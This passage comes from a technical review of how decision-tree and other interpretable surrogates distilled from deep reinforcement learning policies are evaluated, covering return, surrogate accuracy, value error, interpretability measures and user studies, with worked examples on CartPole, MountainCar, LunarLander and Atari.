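The percentage fails because it depends on where the task's designer arbitrarily set the zero of the reward scale. Normalised return avoids this but still depends on the teacher. The MountainCar-v0 teacher in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) averaged a return of −154.05. A surrogate that matched it would score 1 but still fall about 44 short of the solved threshold of −110. If the teacher is barely better than random, the denominator of the normalised return is close to zero, so small differences in return become large differences in score. Papers should therefore report raw returns as well.

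#### Seeds and confidence intervals

Returns vary because each episode starts from a slightly different state and because each run of the extraction method produces a different surrogate. The surrogates differ because the teacher's training, the sampled states and often the tree learner involve chance. Testing one tree for 100 episodes averages out only the variation from starting states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single random seed an anecdote. Dahlin and colleagues' teacher, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.79 points, but this describes one trained network, and another training run could produce a network far outside the interval.

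With n seeds, the standard error of the mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n results, and an approximate 95% interval is the mean ± 1.96 × s/√n. This interval works badly when results are near a task's minimum or maximum score. If four CartPole-v1 surrogates average 500 and a fifth averages 400, the mean is 480 and the interval runs from 441 to 519, although no policy can exceed 500. A bootstrap interval avoids this by repeatedly drawing five results at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting means, here 440 to 500.

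*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but warns that it needs more data to give narrow intervals. With very few runs, the bootstrap also understates uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that intervals based on three runs were too narrow, and it recommends pooling several tasks and resampling the runs separately within each one. Kohler and colleagues use this method.

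The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, which keeps a few extreme ones from dominating, according to *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022). For surrogates, this can hide failures that a user needs to know about. Suppose eight CartPole surrogates average 40, 60, 480, 490, 500, 500, 500 and 500. Their mean is 384 and their interquartile mean is 492.5, although a quarter of them fail almost at once. The interquartile mean is suitable for comparing extraction methods, but anyone who wants to use a particular tree should look at its worst episodes. Even a tree that succeeds in 100 out of 100 episodes could have a failure rate of up to 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

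### Surrogate accuracy

For a set of states S, a teacher π and a surrogate π̂, surrogate accuracy is

A(π̂, S) = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

The sum runs over the states in S, and the bracket is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. Many papers call this measure fidelity, but the word has other meanings. Liu and colleagues use it for the error in predicted Q-values. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a score that rises as the returns in a set of demonstration episodes become more varied.

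The formula applies only to discrete actions. When the action is a continuous force, a tree almost never outputs exactly the same number as its teacher, so researchers instead report the mean squared error or the correlation between the two forces.

A surrogate's accuracy also means little without a baseline. In the ReShap experiments by Qian and colleagues, an A2C teacher chose the same action in all 173,506 states it visited in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. A decision tree with a single leaf would match the teacher in all of them. A useful baseline is the share of states in which the teacher takes its most common action, because a surrogate can reach that accuracy by always choosing that action.

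#### The choice of states

Most papers measure accuracy on states from the teacher's own episodes. This shows how well the surrogate describes what the teacher normally does, but it omits states the surrogate reaches only through its own mistakes. The training data in behaviour cloning omits the same states.

A tree tested on the states it learned from may have memorised them, so careful studies set some states aside for testing. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, measures accuracy on 20,000 state–action pairs kept out of training. Holding out data works best when whole episodes are set aside, because consecutive states in an episode are nearly identical and a random split leaves almost every test state with a close copy in the training data. This similarity also means that 20,000 states from a few episodes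 contain much less information than 20,000 independent ones.

Researchers can also run the surrogate and compare its action in each state with the teacher's. This measure includes the surrogate's mistakes and the states they lead to, but each surrogate is then tested on different states, and the teacher's actions may be as unreliable in unfamiliar states as they are in DAgger. Pooling the states also gives long episodes too much weight. Suppose a CartPole surrogate matches the teacher perfectly for 500 steps in half of its episodes, while in the other half the pole falls after 10 steps, with five of the surrogate's actions wrong. The pooled accuracy is 505 out of 510, or 99%, but the average return is only 255.

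Dahlin and colleagues tested every surrogate on the same grid of states, regardless of which states the policies visit. For MountainCar, they divided position and velocity into 100 steps each, giving 10,000 states. About 6% of these lie beyond the flag, where the episode has already ended. Their CartPole grid has 10 steps for each of four variables. It covers the full range of cart positions and pole angles, including many that a good policy rarely visits, but restricts both velocities to between −0.05 and 0.05. From rest, a single push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.3, so the grid also omits many states that occur in normal play. A grid is impractical for larger tasks, because 10 steps for each of LunarLander's eight variables would give 100 million states.

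### Why the two measures can disagree

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the teacher in 98% of the states it visits on CartPole-v1. In a 500-step episode, the expected number of deviations is

500 × (1 − 0.98) = 10

If a surrogate with 98% accuracy makes errors independently, its chance of completing 500 steps without one is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Its reward can still be anywhere from about 50 to 500, depending on where the errors occur. It earns 500 if they all fall in states where the next push can correct them, and about 50 if every error drops the pole.

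Bastani and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which the two measures rank policies in opposite orders (their Theorem 2.3). The states form a row from s₋ₖ on the left to sₖ on the right, and the agent starts in the middle, at s₀. The rightmost state, sₖ, gives a reward of T − α, where T = 3(k + 1) is the time limit and α is a number between 0 and 1. The best reward, T, lies on a side path that leads down from the last state before the left end. The teacher walks left, turns down at this state and collects T. Two very simple surrogates compete:

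- "Always left" copies the teacher until the turn, misses it, reaches the left end and earns nothing.
- "Always right" walks away from the teacher's goal and collects T − α at the other end.

With T = 30, k is 9. By the calculation in the proof, the "always left" policy disagrees with the teacher on 1/T of the steps, or about 3%, and earns 0 points. The "always right" policy disagrees on 1 − 1/T of the steps, or about 97%, and earns between 29 and 30 of the 30 possible points.

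These percentages should exclude the 20 idle steps after both surrogates finish at step 10, which the proof counts as agreement for "always left" and disagreement for "always right". Without those steps, "always left" disagrees in one of 10 decisions and "always right" in nine of 10, so "always left" still disagrees less often. The loss used in VIPER ranks the surrogates in the order of their returns, with an average loss per step of 1 for "always left" and α/30 for "always right".

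Accuracy can still be useful for judging how well a surrogate explains the teacher. In this example, "always right" is the better replacement for the teacher, but as an explanation it would be wrong about nearly every decision the teacher makes. "Always left" describes nine out of 10 decisions correctly, although it misses the one that earns the reward.

### Measures based on value

A compromise is to compare values instead of actions. Dahlin and colleagues start the teacher and the surrogate from the same m states, record the return each one collects, and calculate

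error = √[(1/m) × Σ (V_teacher(s) − V_surrogate(s))²] / max |V_surrogate(s)|

The estimated values are called empirical value functions, and the error is the squared difference between the teacher's and the surrogate's. This error includes the consequences of each action, so a harmless disagreement adds nothing to it. But squaring the difference also counts improvement over the teacher as error. If the teacher earns −150 from some state, surrogates that earn −130 and −170 have the same error there. The measure also gives equal weight to all starting states, while real MountainCar episodes always begin near the valley floor with the car at rest.

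Liu and colleagues measured how well a tree predicts the teacher's Q-values. Their linear model U-tree splits the state space like an ordinary tree but has a linear formula in each leaf, and there is one tree for each action. The surrogate takes the action with the highest predicted value. They compared it with other trees trained on the states and Q-values recorded while the DQN teacher was learning. The MountainCar results, with the trees in order of their error, were:

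| Surrogate | Mean absolute error in Q | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| M5 model tree | 0.183 | −178.72 |
| M5 regression tree | 0.265 | −200.00 |
| CART | 0.284 | −157.19 |
| Linear model U-tree | 0.467 | −154.57 |

The tree with the largest error in the table earned the most reward, which is possible because the action depends only on which Q-value is highest. Suppose the teacher's values for left and right are 90 and 92. A surrogate that predicts 80 and 82 is off by 10 points but chooses correctly, while one that predicts 91.5 and 91 is off by at most 1.5 but chooses wrongly. Liu and colleagues give another reason. M5 and CART fit all the recorded data equally, including the teacher's poor early play, while the U-tree fits the most recent data more closely.

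Q-value error still gives some information about return. Two other methods in the same test had errors of 2.8 and 3.8 and scored below −190. On CartPole, the U-tree had the smallest error and the highest return.

Green and Sheppard found a sharper conflict between accuracy and reward in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*. Their CartPole teacher earned the full 500 points. Pruning the trees that imitated it reduced the median error in Q from 3.30 to 1.13, but also lowered the return from 19.4 to 15.2. Both returns were below the 21.4 earned by a random policy.

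On MountainCar, their surrogates of one teacher had median errors between 131 and 158 and never reached the flag. Surrogates of a second teacher had errors between 462 and 497 and returns of about −154. The two teachers' Q-values may be on different scales, so this comparison is weaker than the one on CartPole. But with their discount factor of 0.99, no discounted return on MountainCar can be below −100, so an error above 400 means the Q-values of the teacher, the tree or both were far outside the possible range. These surrogates still did nearly as well as their teacher, which is possible because the choice of action depends only on how the Q-values rank.

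### Accuracy, value error and reward on three tasks

Dahlin and colleagues measured accuracy, value error and return on the same surrogates. They used behaviour cloning to train axis-parallel and soft trees of depths 2 to 9 from DQN teachers on MountainCar-v0 and CartPole-v0, with equal numbers of training states for each action.

On MountainCar, the accuracy of the axis-parallel trees rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly exceeded the teacher's return. Among the soft trees, the depth-5 tree had the highest accuracy and was the only one whose confidence interval Dahlin and colleagues describe as overlapping the teacher's. Value error hardly changed with depth, and for axis-parallel trees it rose slightly as returns improved. The researchers concluded that accuracy predicted return better than value error did, but they tested only 16 trees and one rather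 weak teacher.

Neither measure was much use on CartPole, because the task was too easy to separate the surrogates. The teacher earned 200 in every test episode, and so did an axis-parallel tree with only three splits. Axis-parallel trees had nearly the same accuracy and return at every depth. Their value error mostly fell with depth, up to depth 8, but their returns had little room to improve. Soft trees were most accurate at depth 9, but those that reached a return of 200 within the confidence bounds had depths 2 to 5 and 7. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the grid contains too many states that do not occur in real episodes.

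The third task, CarRacing-v0, requires the agent to drive a lap using 96 × 96-pixel images, choosing from 12 combinations of steering, acceleration and braking. A grid over images is impossible, so accuracy was measured on a random tenth of the teacher's recorded frames. Each of three tracks had its own DQN teacher, and another teacher was trained on all three together. The surrogates were axis-parallel trees and kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current image with stored examples. Soft trees could not complete the task.

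Here accuracy and return rose together. On single tracks, trees of depth 16 or more had nearly perfect accuracy and earned the same returns as their teachers. With all three tracks, trees needed a depth of 20 and an accuracy above 99% to match their teachers' returns. The kernel machines that reached 100% accuracy drove as well as the teacher, and the rest, with accuracies of up to about 60%, were unusable.

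The near-perfect scores may only reflect memorisation of a single lap. The car always starts at the same point, so a deterministic teacher should drive the same lap in every episode. The frame counts support this, since the ten laps recorded on each track produced 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 frames, all multiples of ten, as ten identical laps would. If so, nearly every test frame has an exact copy in the training data, and a tree that has memorised one lap can repeat it from the same start. The results then show that a surrogate with perfect accuracy earns the same reward as its teacher, which is true by definition, but they don't show how much reward a surrogate loses at 90% or 95% accuracy.

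### LunarLander with a weak teacher

ReShap provides a clear case of disagreement on a standard control task. Qian and colleagues trained DQN, A2C and PPO teachers on LunarLander and imitated each one with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression, using behaviour cloning. They report returns as a percentage of the teacher's:

| Teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
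|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The tree agreed with the DQN teacher in 78.0% of states, and the logistic regression agreed in 73.0%. But the logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's episode reward and nearly twice the teacher's.

The most likely reason is that the teacher was poor. Even strong LunarLander agents rarely average much more than 300 points, so if a surrogate earned 198% of the teacher's return, the teacher probably averaged about 150 or less, below the solved threshold of 200. A surrogate can outscore a weak teacher by failing to copy the teacher's mistakes. The logistic regression divides the state space with a few straight boundaries, so it may have smoothed out some erratic decisions that the tree reproduced. Qian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

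The percentages alone are not enough to determine the size of the gap. Suppose a random policy averages −180. If the teacher earned 100 points, the normalised returns would be 0.81 for the tree and 1.35 for the logistic regression. If the teacher earned 20, they would be 0.95 and 1.10, a much smaller difference.

The two accuracies may not be directly comparable either. Qian and colleagues evaluated full, unpruned LunarLander trees. Such trees normally fit their own training states almost perfectly, so the 78.0% was probably measured on other states. If those were the states each surrogate visited, the tree and the logistic regression were tested on different states. Both 78.0% and 45.6% describe the full tree, not the three-level one printed in the paper.

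Qian and colleagues treated return as the main measure and accuracy as a secondary check, which makes sense if the surrogate is meant to replace the teacher. But the 198.4% result is a warning sign if the surrogate is meant to explain the teacher, because a policy that lands much better than the teacher must be doing something important differently.

### Two Atari cases

Qian and Zhao had reported similar conflicts in October 2025. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with its PPO teacher in 82.9% of states but earned much less reward. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed with its DQN teacher in only 54.7% of states but earned slightly more. RoadRunner has 18 actions, and some may have the same effect in a given situation, such as moving with and without pressing the fire button. If the surrogate and teacher choose different actions with the same effect, accuracy still counts a disagreement.

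ReShap appears to rework this paper. The two share two authors, both Atari games and much of the user study's design, but ReShap has a new title and a third author, adds LunarLander, and does not cite the earlier paper. It also drops the boundary states on which Qian and Zhao trained their surrogates. The papers therefore do not independently confirm each other, and their accuracy figures are for different surrogates even when the game, the teacher's algorithm and the type of surrogate are the same.

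### Choosing a measure

Return is the right measure for a surrogate that will replace the teacher. It is best reported as raw values over several seeds, with the worst episodes alongside the average. Two policies with equal returns can still differ in ways the reward does not capture, such as how abruptly they switch between actions.

For a surrogate that will explain the teacher, accuracy matters more than episode reward, and it is preferably measured on whole teacher episodes held out from the surrogate's training. Researchers could weight each state by how much a wrong action there might reduce the reward, as VIPER does in training, so that many easy matches don't hide a few critical mistakes. Suppose 49 out of 50 states have a weight of 2 and the other has a weight of 80. A surrogate that errs only in that state has a plain accuracy of 98%, but a weighted accuracy of 98/178, or 55%.

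The choice of states also matters for this weighted version. Bastani and colleagues proved that if researchers sum the exact loss of each action over the states the surrogate visits, the total equals the difference between the two returns. These losses can show where the surrogate loses reward when it replaces the teacher, but they add no evidence that it explains the teacher. To get that evidence, researchers have to apply the weights to states from the teacher's own episodes.

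## How is a surrogate's interpretability measured?

Most papers estimate a surrogate's interpretability by counting something about the policy, such as its nodes or parameters, and assume that a lower count makes it easier to read. Only a few researchers have tested policies with people. Researchers can also run the policies to measure return and surrogate accuracy, but these don't measure whether a person can understand the surrogate.

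### The two senses of simulatability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave the usual definition of simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton added that simulatability could refer to either the amount of work a single prediction takes or the size of the whole model.

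A decision tree's individual actions are easier to explain than its whole policy. A full axis-parallel tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests, but choosing any one action takes only 10 comparisons. An operator can therefore check in a minute why the agent just fired an engine, but an engineer who wants to know every situation in which the agent fires that engine has to read the entire tree.

Lipton acknowledged that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human thinking keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. No family of models is therefore interpretable by nature, and a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also described a separate property, decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. CartPole's inputs meet this requirement because they are named physical quantities, while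 anonymous features computed by another neural network do not.

These definitions come from supervised learning, where a model makes one prediction per input. A control policy acts hundreds of times in an episode, and Kohler and colleagues suggest that a person might have to read it again at every step. They added up the computing time over whole episodes and found the same trade-offs. But on CartPole, this sum would make a policy that balances the pole for 500 steps look 25 times harder to understand than an equally complex one that drops it after 20.

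There is no standard test of simulatability with people either, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes. That paper measured the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. An earlier study it cites measured how far people's estimates were from the output of a linear model.

### Depth, nodes and parameters

Depth is a common measure for trees, but it leaves out how much work each test takes. Engelhardt and colleagues solved LunarLander-v2 with an oblique tree of depth 2, which sounds tiny. Each of its three nodes holds eight weights and a threshold, and each of its four leaves holds an action, so the tree has

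3 × 9 + 4 = 31 parameters

To find one action, a reader has to evaluate two nodes, which takes 16 multiplications. An axis-parallel tree of the same depth needs two comparisons and no multiplication.

Counting nodes has the same weakness, since the LunarLander tree has only three. It also ignores how the nodes are arranged. Seven tests can form a balanced tree that uses three of them to choose each action, or a chain that may use all seven. Ringer and Tokic also count leaves, but a binary tree always has one more leaf than tests, so the leaf count adds no information for a single tree. It can, however, be read as the number of if–then rules, because each leaf corresponds to one rule.

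A parameter count includes the weights inside the nodes. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use this measure for oblique trees that control continuous actions. Each leaf holds a linear formula for the action, which a leaf count would miss. Their method reduces the number of parameters by removing variables that contribute little and merging neighbouring leaves.

But two trees with the same number of parameters can differ in how hard they are to read. An axis-parallel tree with 10 tests and 11 leaves also has 31 parameters, if each test counts as two (the variable and the threshold). A reader can follow it by comparing one variable with one threshold at a time, but has to add up positions, velocities, angles and leg contacts to follow the LunarLander tree.

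The teacher parameter counts reported by Engelhardt and colleagues include networks used only in training. Their total of 134,656 for the MountainCar DQN covers the network that chooses actions, which has 67,328 parameters, and a target network, a copy that stabilises training. The PPO totals include a second network that estimates V, and the TD3 totals include two networks that estimate Q, as well as a copy of all three networks. The last column of the table gives the count for the acting network alone, calculated from the network sizes that reproduce the reported totals.

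| Task | Teacher | Tree depth | Tree parameters | Teacher parameters, as reported | Acting network only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot-v1 | DQN | 1 | 9 | 136,710 | 68,355 |
| CartPole-v1 | PPO | 1 | 7 | 9,155 | 4,610 |
| CartPole-SwingUp-v1 | DQN | 7 | 890 | 534,534 | 267,267 |
| LunarLander-v2 | PPO | 2 | 31 | 9,797 | 4,996 |
| MountainCar-v0 | DQN | 1 | 5 | 134,656 | 67,328 |
| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | TD3 | 1 | 5 | 732,406 | 121,801 |
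| Pendulum-v1 | TD3 | 5 | 156 | 734,806 | 122,201 |

The correction reduces the teachers' measured size by a factor of two to six, but the trees are still about 160 to 24,000 times smaller. This difference in size doesn't establish whether a person can follow a tree with 890 parameters.

### Reading an oblique rule

The CartPole tree has a single node. With x and v for the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω for the pole's angle and angular velocity, its test is

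4.904x − 0.1829v + 19.1497θ + 1.5203ω ≤ −0.0003

If this holds, the tree pushes left, and otherwise it pushes right. (The paper omits the actions, but the reverse assignment would drop the pole.) The rule is short enough to read in full, and a reader can work out any action with four multiplications, so it is highly simulatable, in Lipton's first sense. Yet Engelhardt and colleagues consider it difficult to interpret, because a sum of a position, a velocity, an angle and an angular velocity has no direct physical meaning.

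The sign of the position weight shows the difficulty. Suppose the cart is 0.1 units right of centre and the pole is upright and at rest. The sum is 0.49, so the tree pushes the cart right, further from the centre. This makes sense, even though it looks like a mistake, because the push tips the pole left and the cart returns towards the centre as it follows the pole.

The sizes of the weights can also be misleading. The angle's weight is about four times the position's, but the angle never exceeds 0.21 radians before the episode ends, while the position can reach 2.4. At these limits, the position contributes 11.8 to the sum and the angle contributes 4.0.

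#### Sensitivity analysis

Engelhardt and colleagues therefore measured each variable's importance by varying its weight from −100% to 200% of its original value, one weight at a time, then rerunning the tree and recording the return. They also raised and lowered the threshold by up to the average size of the weights, about 6.4 for this rule.

On CartPole, the pole's angle mattered most. Lowering its weight reduced the return, while raising it did no harm. The threshold had to stay close to zero so that the tree would respond to a slight lean in either direction. Changing the weight of the cart's velocity made no difference, and setting it to zero left the results for the other weights essentially unchanged. The rule could therefore drop the cart's velocity, one of its four quantities, which could not be found from a parameter count.

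In this case the most and least important variables also had the largest and smallest weights. Engelhardt and colleagues call this a coincidence because it did not hold for many other nodes they examined.

For LunarLander, each variable's weight was changed in all three nodes at once. Vertical velocity mattered most, followed by the angle and horizontal velocity. The two leg contacts mattered least, because the legs are off the ground for most of the episode and the landing has usually succeeded or failed by the time they touch it. Setting the leg-contact weights to zero changed the curves only slightly. Removing these weights, two per node, would reduce the tree from 31 parameters to 25.

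The analysis takes much less computation than calculating Shapley values from the returns of many episodes, and it separates the effect of strengthening a variable from that of weakening it. But it changes variables one at a time, so it can miss the importance of two variables that substitute for each other. It also measures which variables the tree's reward depends on, and the teacher may rely on different ones.

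#### Distance to the boundary

Another aid is a plot of each state's distance from a node's boundary over an episode. The boundary is where the weighted sum equals the threshold. The plot works for any number of state variables. Engelhardt and colleagues found two kinds of nodes. At an equilibrium node, the distance falls to nearly zero and stays there, as it did at all three LunarLander nodes until touchdown. At a swing-up node, the distance does not settle, because the node switches actions to add energy.

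This sometimes gives an oblique rule a physical meaning. In a depth-3 tree for Pendulum, the first node's boundary is roughly ω = −5.3 sin θ when the pendulum is near upright. Engelhardt and colleagues compare this with the speed at which a pendulum would coast to rest exactly upright. They give that speed as −5.5 sin(θ/2), but their own energy equation gives about −7.7 sin(θ/2), or −3.9θ for small angles. The tree therefore steers the pendulum towards the top somewhat faster than coasting requires, and has to brake it. Most readers could not work this out from the weights without the plot and some mechanics.

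### Inference time and program size

Trees and neural networks consist of different parts, so counting nodes and parameters does not compare them fairly. Kohler and colleagues instead use two measurements that apply to any policy, one for each of Lipton's senses. They use the time a computer needs to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

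Both measurements depend heavily on how the policy is programmed. Normally, a program calls a stored policy and a software library does the arithmetic, often on whole arrays at once. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies in this form, those of the same family almost always got similar results, even if one had many more parameters than another. The fixed overhead of calling the library probably hid the difference.

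They therefore first "unfold" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python that carries out one operation after another, with every weight and threshold visible. They then run all the programs on the same type of processor for 100 episodes.

#### A linear policy by hand

The linear MountainCar policy worked through earlier is one of these unfolded programs. At position x = −0.5, it pushes the car in its direction of motion when the velocity v is either +0.02 or −0.02. Computing each action takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, which is tedious but possible by hand.

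To understand the whole policy, a reader can subtract one score from another. The score for left (0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575) is higher than the score for right (−0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054) when

v < 0.0443x + 0.0133

At x = −0.5, the action switches at a velocity of about −0.009. A car rolling left more slowly than this is pushed right, against its motion, which those two cases do not show. The car coasts only when it is already moving right quickly, for example above 0.048 at x = 0.

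Engelhardt and colleagues' one-node tree for the same task accelerates right if 0.3072x − 34.55v ≤ −0.1461, or equivalently if v is at least 0.0089x + 0.0042, and left otherwise. At x = −0.5, it switches direction almost exactly at zero velocity. The two policies have a similar structure, but the linear one is written with nine coefficients and the tree with three, so part of the difference in size comes from notation.

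#### Why the rankings change

Kohler and colleagues measured the interpretability of unfolded policies for the classic control tasks by inference time and by size. Trees ranked as more interpretable than neural networks by inference time, but when the measure was size, networks could rank above trees with a similar number of parameters.

Two CartPole policies show how this can happen. A full axis-parallel tree of depth 7 has 127 tests and 128 leaves, but it uses only seven tests to choose an action. A network with two hidden layers of two units has just 22 weights and biases, which fit in about a dozen lines of code, but it uses all of them for every action. Each policy is more interpretable in one of Lipton's two senses, the tree because it is quicker to run and the network because it is shorter to write out, so it makes little sense to ask which is more interpretable overall.

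Inference time and size in bytes are both imperfect measures of interpretability. A processor multiplies two numbers about as fast as it compares them, but a person takes longer to multiply, so inference time probably understates how much easier an axis-parallel tree is to follow by hand. Size in bytes depends on details that don't affect understanding, such as the number of digits in each coefficient. If a tree is written as nested if-statements, standard Python formatting also indents each level by four more spaces, which adds whitespace to the byte count of deep trees. Neither measure accounts for whether the variables are meaningful.

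Kohler and colleagues list two further limits. They did not study sparse policies, in which many weights are zero, although sparsity could shorten inference considerably. Programs with loops are also a problem because the number of repetitions may depend on the state, so the length of the unfolded program could change from step to step.

Kohler and colleagues cite their method's agreement with earlier user studies as evidence for it. Those studies found that trees are easier to understand than equations and that a tree's size affects how interpretable people consider it. However, the studies mostly concerned classification, and Kohler and colleagues did not test their own policies on people.

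### Verification time

Another possible measure is the time a computer needs to prove something about a policy. The user specifies a range of states and a range of actions, and a program called a solver searches for a state in the first range that leads to an action in the second. For LunarLander, the user might check whether the policy ever pushes downwards when the craft is close to the ground. The solver returns "SAT" if such a state exists, which means the craft may crash, and "UNSAT" if it has proved that there is none.

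Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries for each task and recorded how long the solver took. Verification time fell roughly exponentially as the policies became smaller or faster to run, which the researchers count as further support for their two measurements.

The support is limited because the experiment covered only neural networks. Trees need a different solver, so a difference in verification time between trees and networks could come from the software. The experiment can't show whether trees are easier to verify than networks, or whether inference time and size compare the two families correctly. Among networks, a larger one takes more bytes, more time to run and more time to verify, so almost any measure of size would have given a similar result. The reported times also cover only queries answered "UNSAT", and random queries may differ from the questions a safety engineer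 would ask.

Verification time also doesn't necessarily reflect how well a person can understand a surrogate. For example, VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong is easy for software to analyse but too large for a person to read.

### Studies with people

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, tested CartPole policies on 15 people in an online questionnaire. Each participant worked with three policies:

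- an axis-parallel decision tree;
- a decision list, which is a tree in which every test either gives an action at once or leads to the next test;
- a simplified neural network.

For each policy, participants saw five states and worked out which way the policy would push the cart. They then rated how interpretable and usable they found it.

The type of policy affected the ratings (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001), and people rated both the tree and the list above the network. They also completed the five questions faster with the tree and the list than with the network (Friedman's Q(2) = 26, p < 0.0001). With 15 people and three policies, Q can't exceed 30, so the order of completion times must have been similar for nearly everyone.

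The comparison understated the network's difficulty because Silva and colleagues had limited its weights to two possible values and removed its non-linear steps, to spare participants the full calculation. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on the task.

However, Silva and colleagues do not report how many answers were correct, so people may have been faster with the tree because it is easier to follow or because they were careless and made mistakes. The questions also covered only the first sense of simulatability. Nobody had to describe the whole policy, predict where it would fail, or say anything about the teacher.

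Qian and colleagues ran a larger study, but its results are less informative. They showed 50 people a decision tree for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action the tree would choose in four states. They recorded the answers and response times and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They chart the distribution of responses but do not state the overall accuracy or average time.

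The study tested only one tree and no other policy, so it can't show that trees are easier to follow than linear policies or networks, or how understanding changes with size. Qian and colleagues acknowledge its narrow scope. They also say that the task follows a protocol from Kohler and colleagues, whose method was designed to avoid using human participants.

The printed questions don't match the printed tree. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the tree tests features 7, 11 and 13 against thresholds of about 20 or less, so nobody could use it to answer them. The questions fit the tree in the earlier paper by Qian and Zhao, which tests features 12, 4 and 2. In the second question, for example, these features are about 6,893, 765 and 6,188, all below that tree's thresholds of about 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695, so the answer is action 7. The 50 participants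 probably saw the earlier tree, but the newer paper reports return and accuracy for a different surrogate.

Even with the right tree, the task would mainly test whether people can compare numbers. The features come from an image-processing network and have no names, so a participant could answer every question correctly without learning anything about how the agent plays Ms. Pac-Man. The printed tree also has only three levels, so its being easy to read doesn't show that the full tree, whose return the paper reports, is easy to read.

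Most papers on surrogates include no user study. Engelhardt and colleagues state that they did not evaluate human judgement, and they assume that simple rules and few parameters make their trees interpretable. Ringer and Tokic also rely on counts, but think controlled user studies are still needed.

### Language models as readers

Since user studies are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried language models instead. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a score called LINT, which works like a game of retelling:

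1. One copy of GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in everyday language.
2. A second copy checks that the explanation avoids programming jargon, so that it does not simply dictate the code.
3. A third copy tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone, with five attempts.
4. The score is the similarity between the behaviour of the original and that of the best reconstruction.

They tested the score on programs deliberately made harder to read. For ten short C programs, GPT-4 rebuilt all the readable versions correctly and none of the obfuscated ones, which were winning entries in a contest for incomprehensible code. For 20 computer-written policies for the strategy game MicroRTS, the reconstruction chose the same action as the original in 94.5% of states. Adding 10 useless lines to each policy reduced this to 86.6%, and adding 23 reduced it to 73.2%. That is no better than the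 study's baseline of 73.3%, which is how often another policy picked at random from the set agreed with the original. Ten human-written policies showed the same downward trend.

The score responds to clutter, but Bashir and colleagues did not compare it with human readers, and they regard user studies as the gold standard. They warn that a language model may use knowledge of a game that the intended audience lacks. They also did not test the score on Gym tasks or on oblique trees, where the difficulty lies in a few opaque numbers. Because LINT allows numbers in the explanation, a language model could pass on the CartPole rule perfectly by repeating its four weights, without making the rule any clearer. Kohler and colleagues decided against the approach because querying a language model for tens of thousands of policies would be too slow.

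More recently, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used a language model as an additional judge of how explainable their rules are, alongside the parameter count. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. On CartPole, a language model could easily use general information about the task, rather than the tree, to predict a push to the right when the pole leans right. People with some intuition for physics could do the same. A fair test would therefore also put the same questions to readers who have not seen the surrogate, and include states in which it acts unexpectedly, such as pushing an off-centre cart further from the centre.

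## How much reward do surrogates lose on the classic control tasks?

On CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, a surrogate usually earns nearly as much reward as a good teacher. Losses tend to be larger on Pendulum and LunarLander, where they depend heavily on the tree's type and size and on the states used to train it.

### Returns by task

Most of the exact figures come from three groups. Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on CartPole. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained trees of depth 3 by behaviour cloning and averaged five runs. The same group's 2023 paper, *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, introduced ITER, which also trains each tree on states that the tree itself visits. Ringer and Tokic fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. The table shows their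 trees before pruning.

| Task | Teacher | Teacher return | Surrogate return | Surrogate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 200 steps (variant) | policy gradient | 200 | 200 | axis-parallel tree, 1 test | Bastani and colleagues |
| CartPole-v0 | PPO | 200 | 200 | axis-parallel tree, depth 3 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) |
| CartPole-v1 | PPO | 500 | 500 | oblique tree, depth 1 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) |
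| CartPole-v1 | PPO | 500 | 488 | axis-parallel tree, up to 1,024 leaves | Ringer and Tokic |
| MountainCar-v0 | DQN | −101.1 | −105.3 | axis-parallel tree, depth 3 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) |
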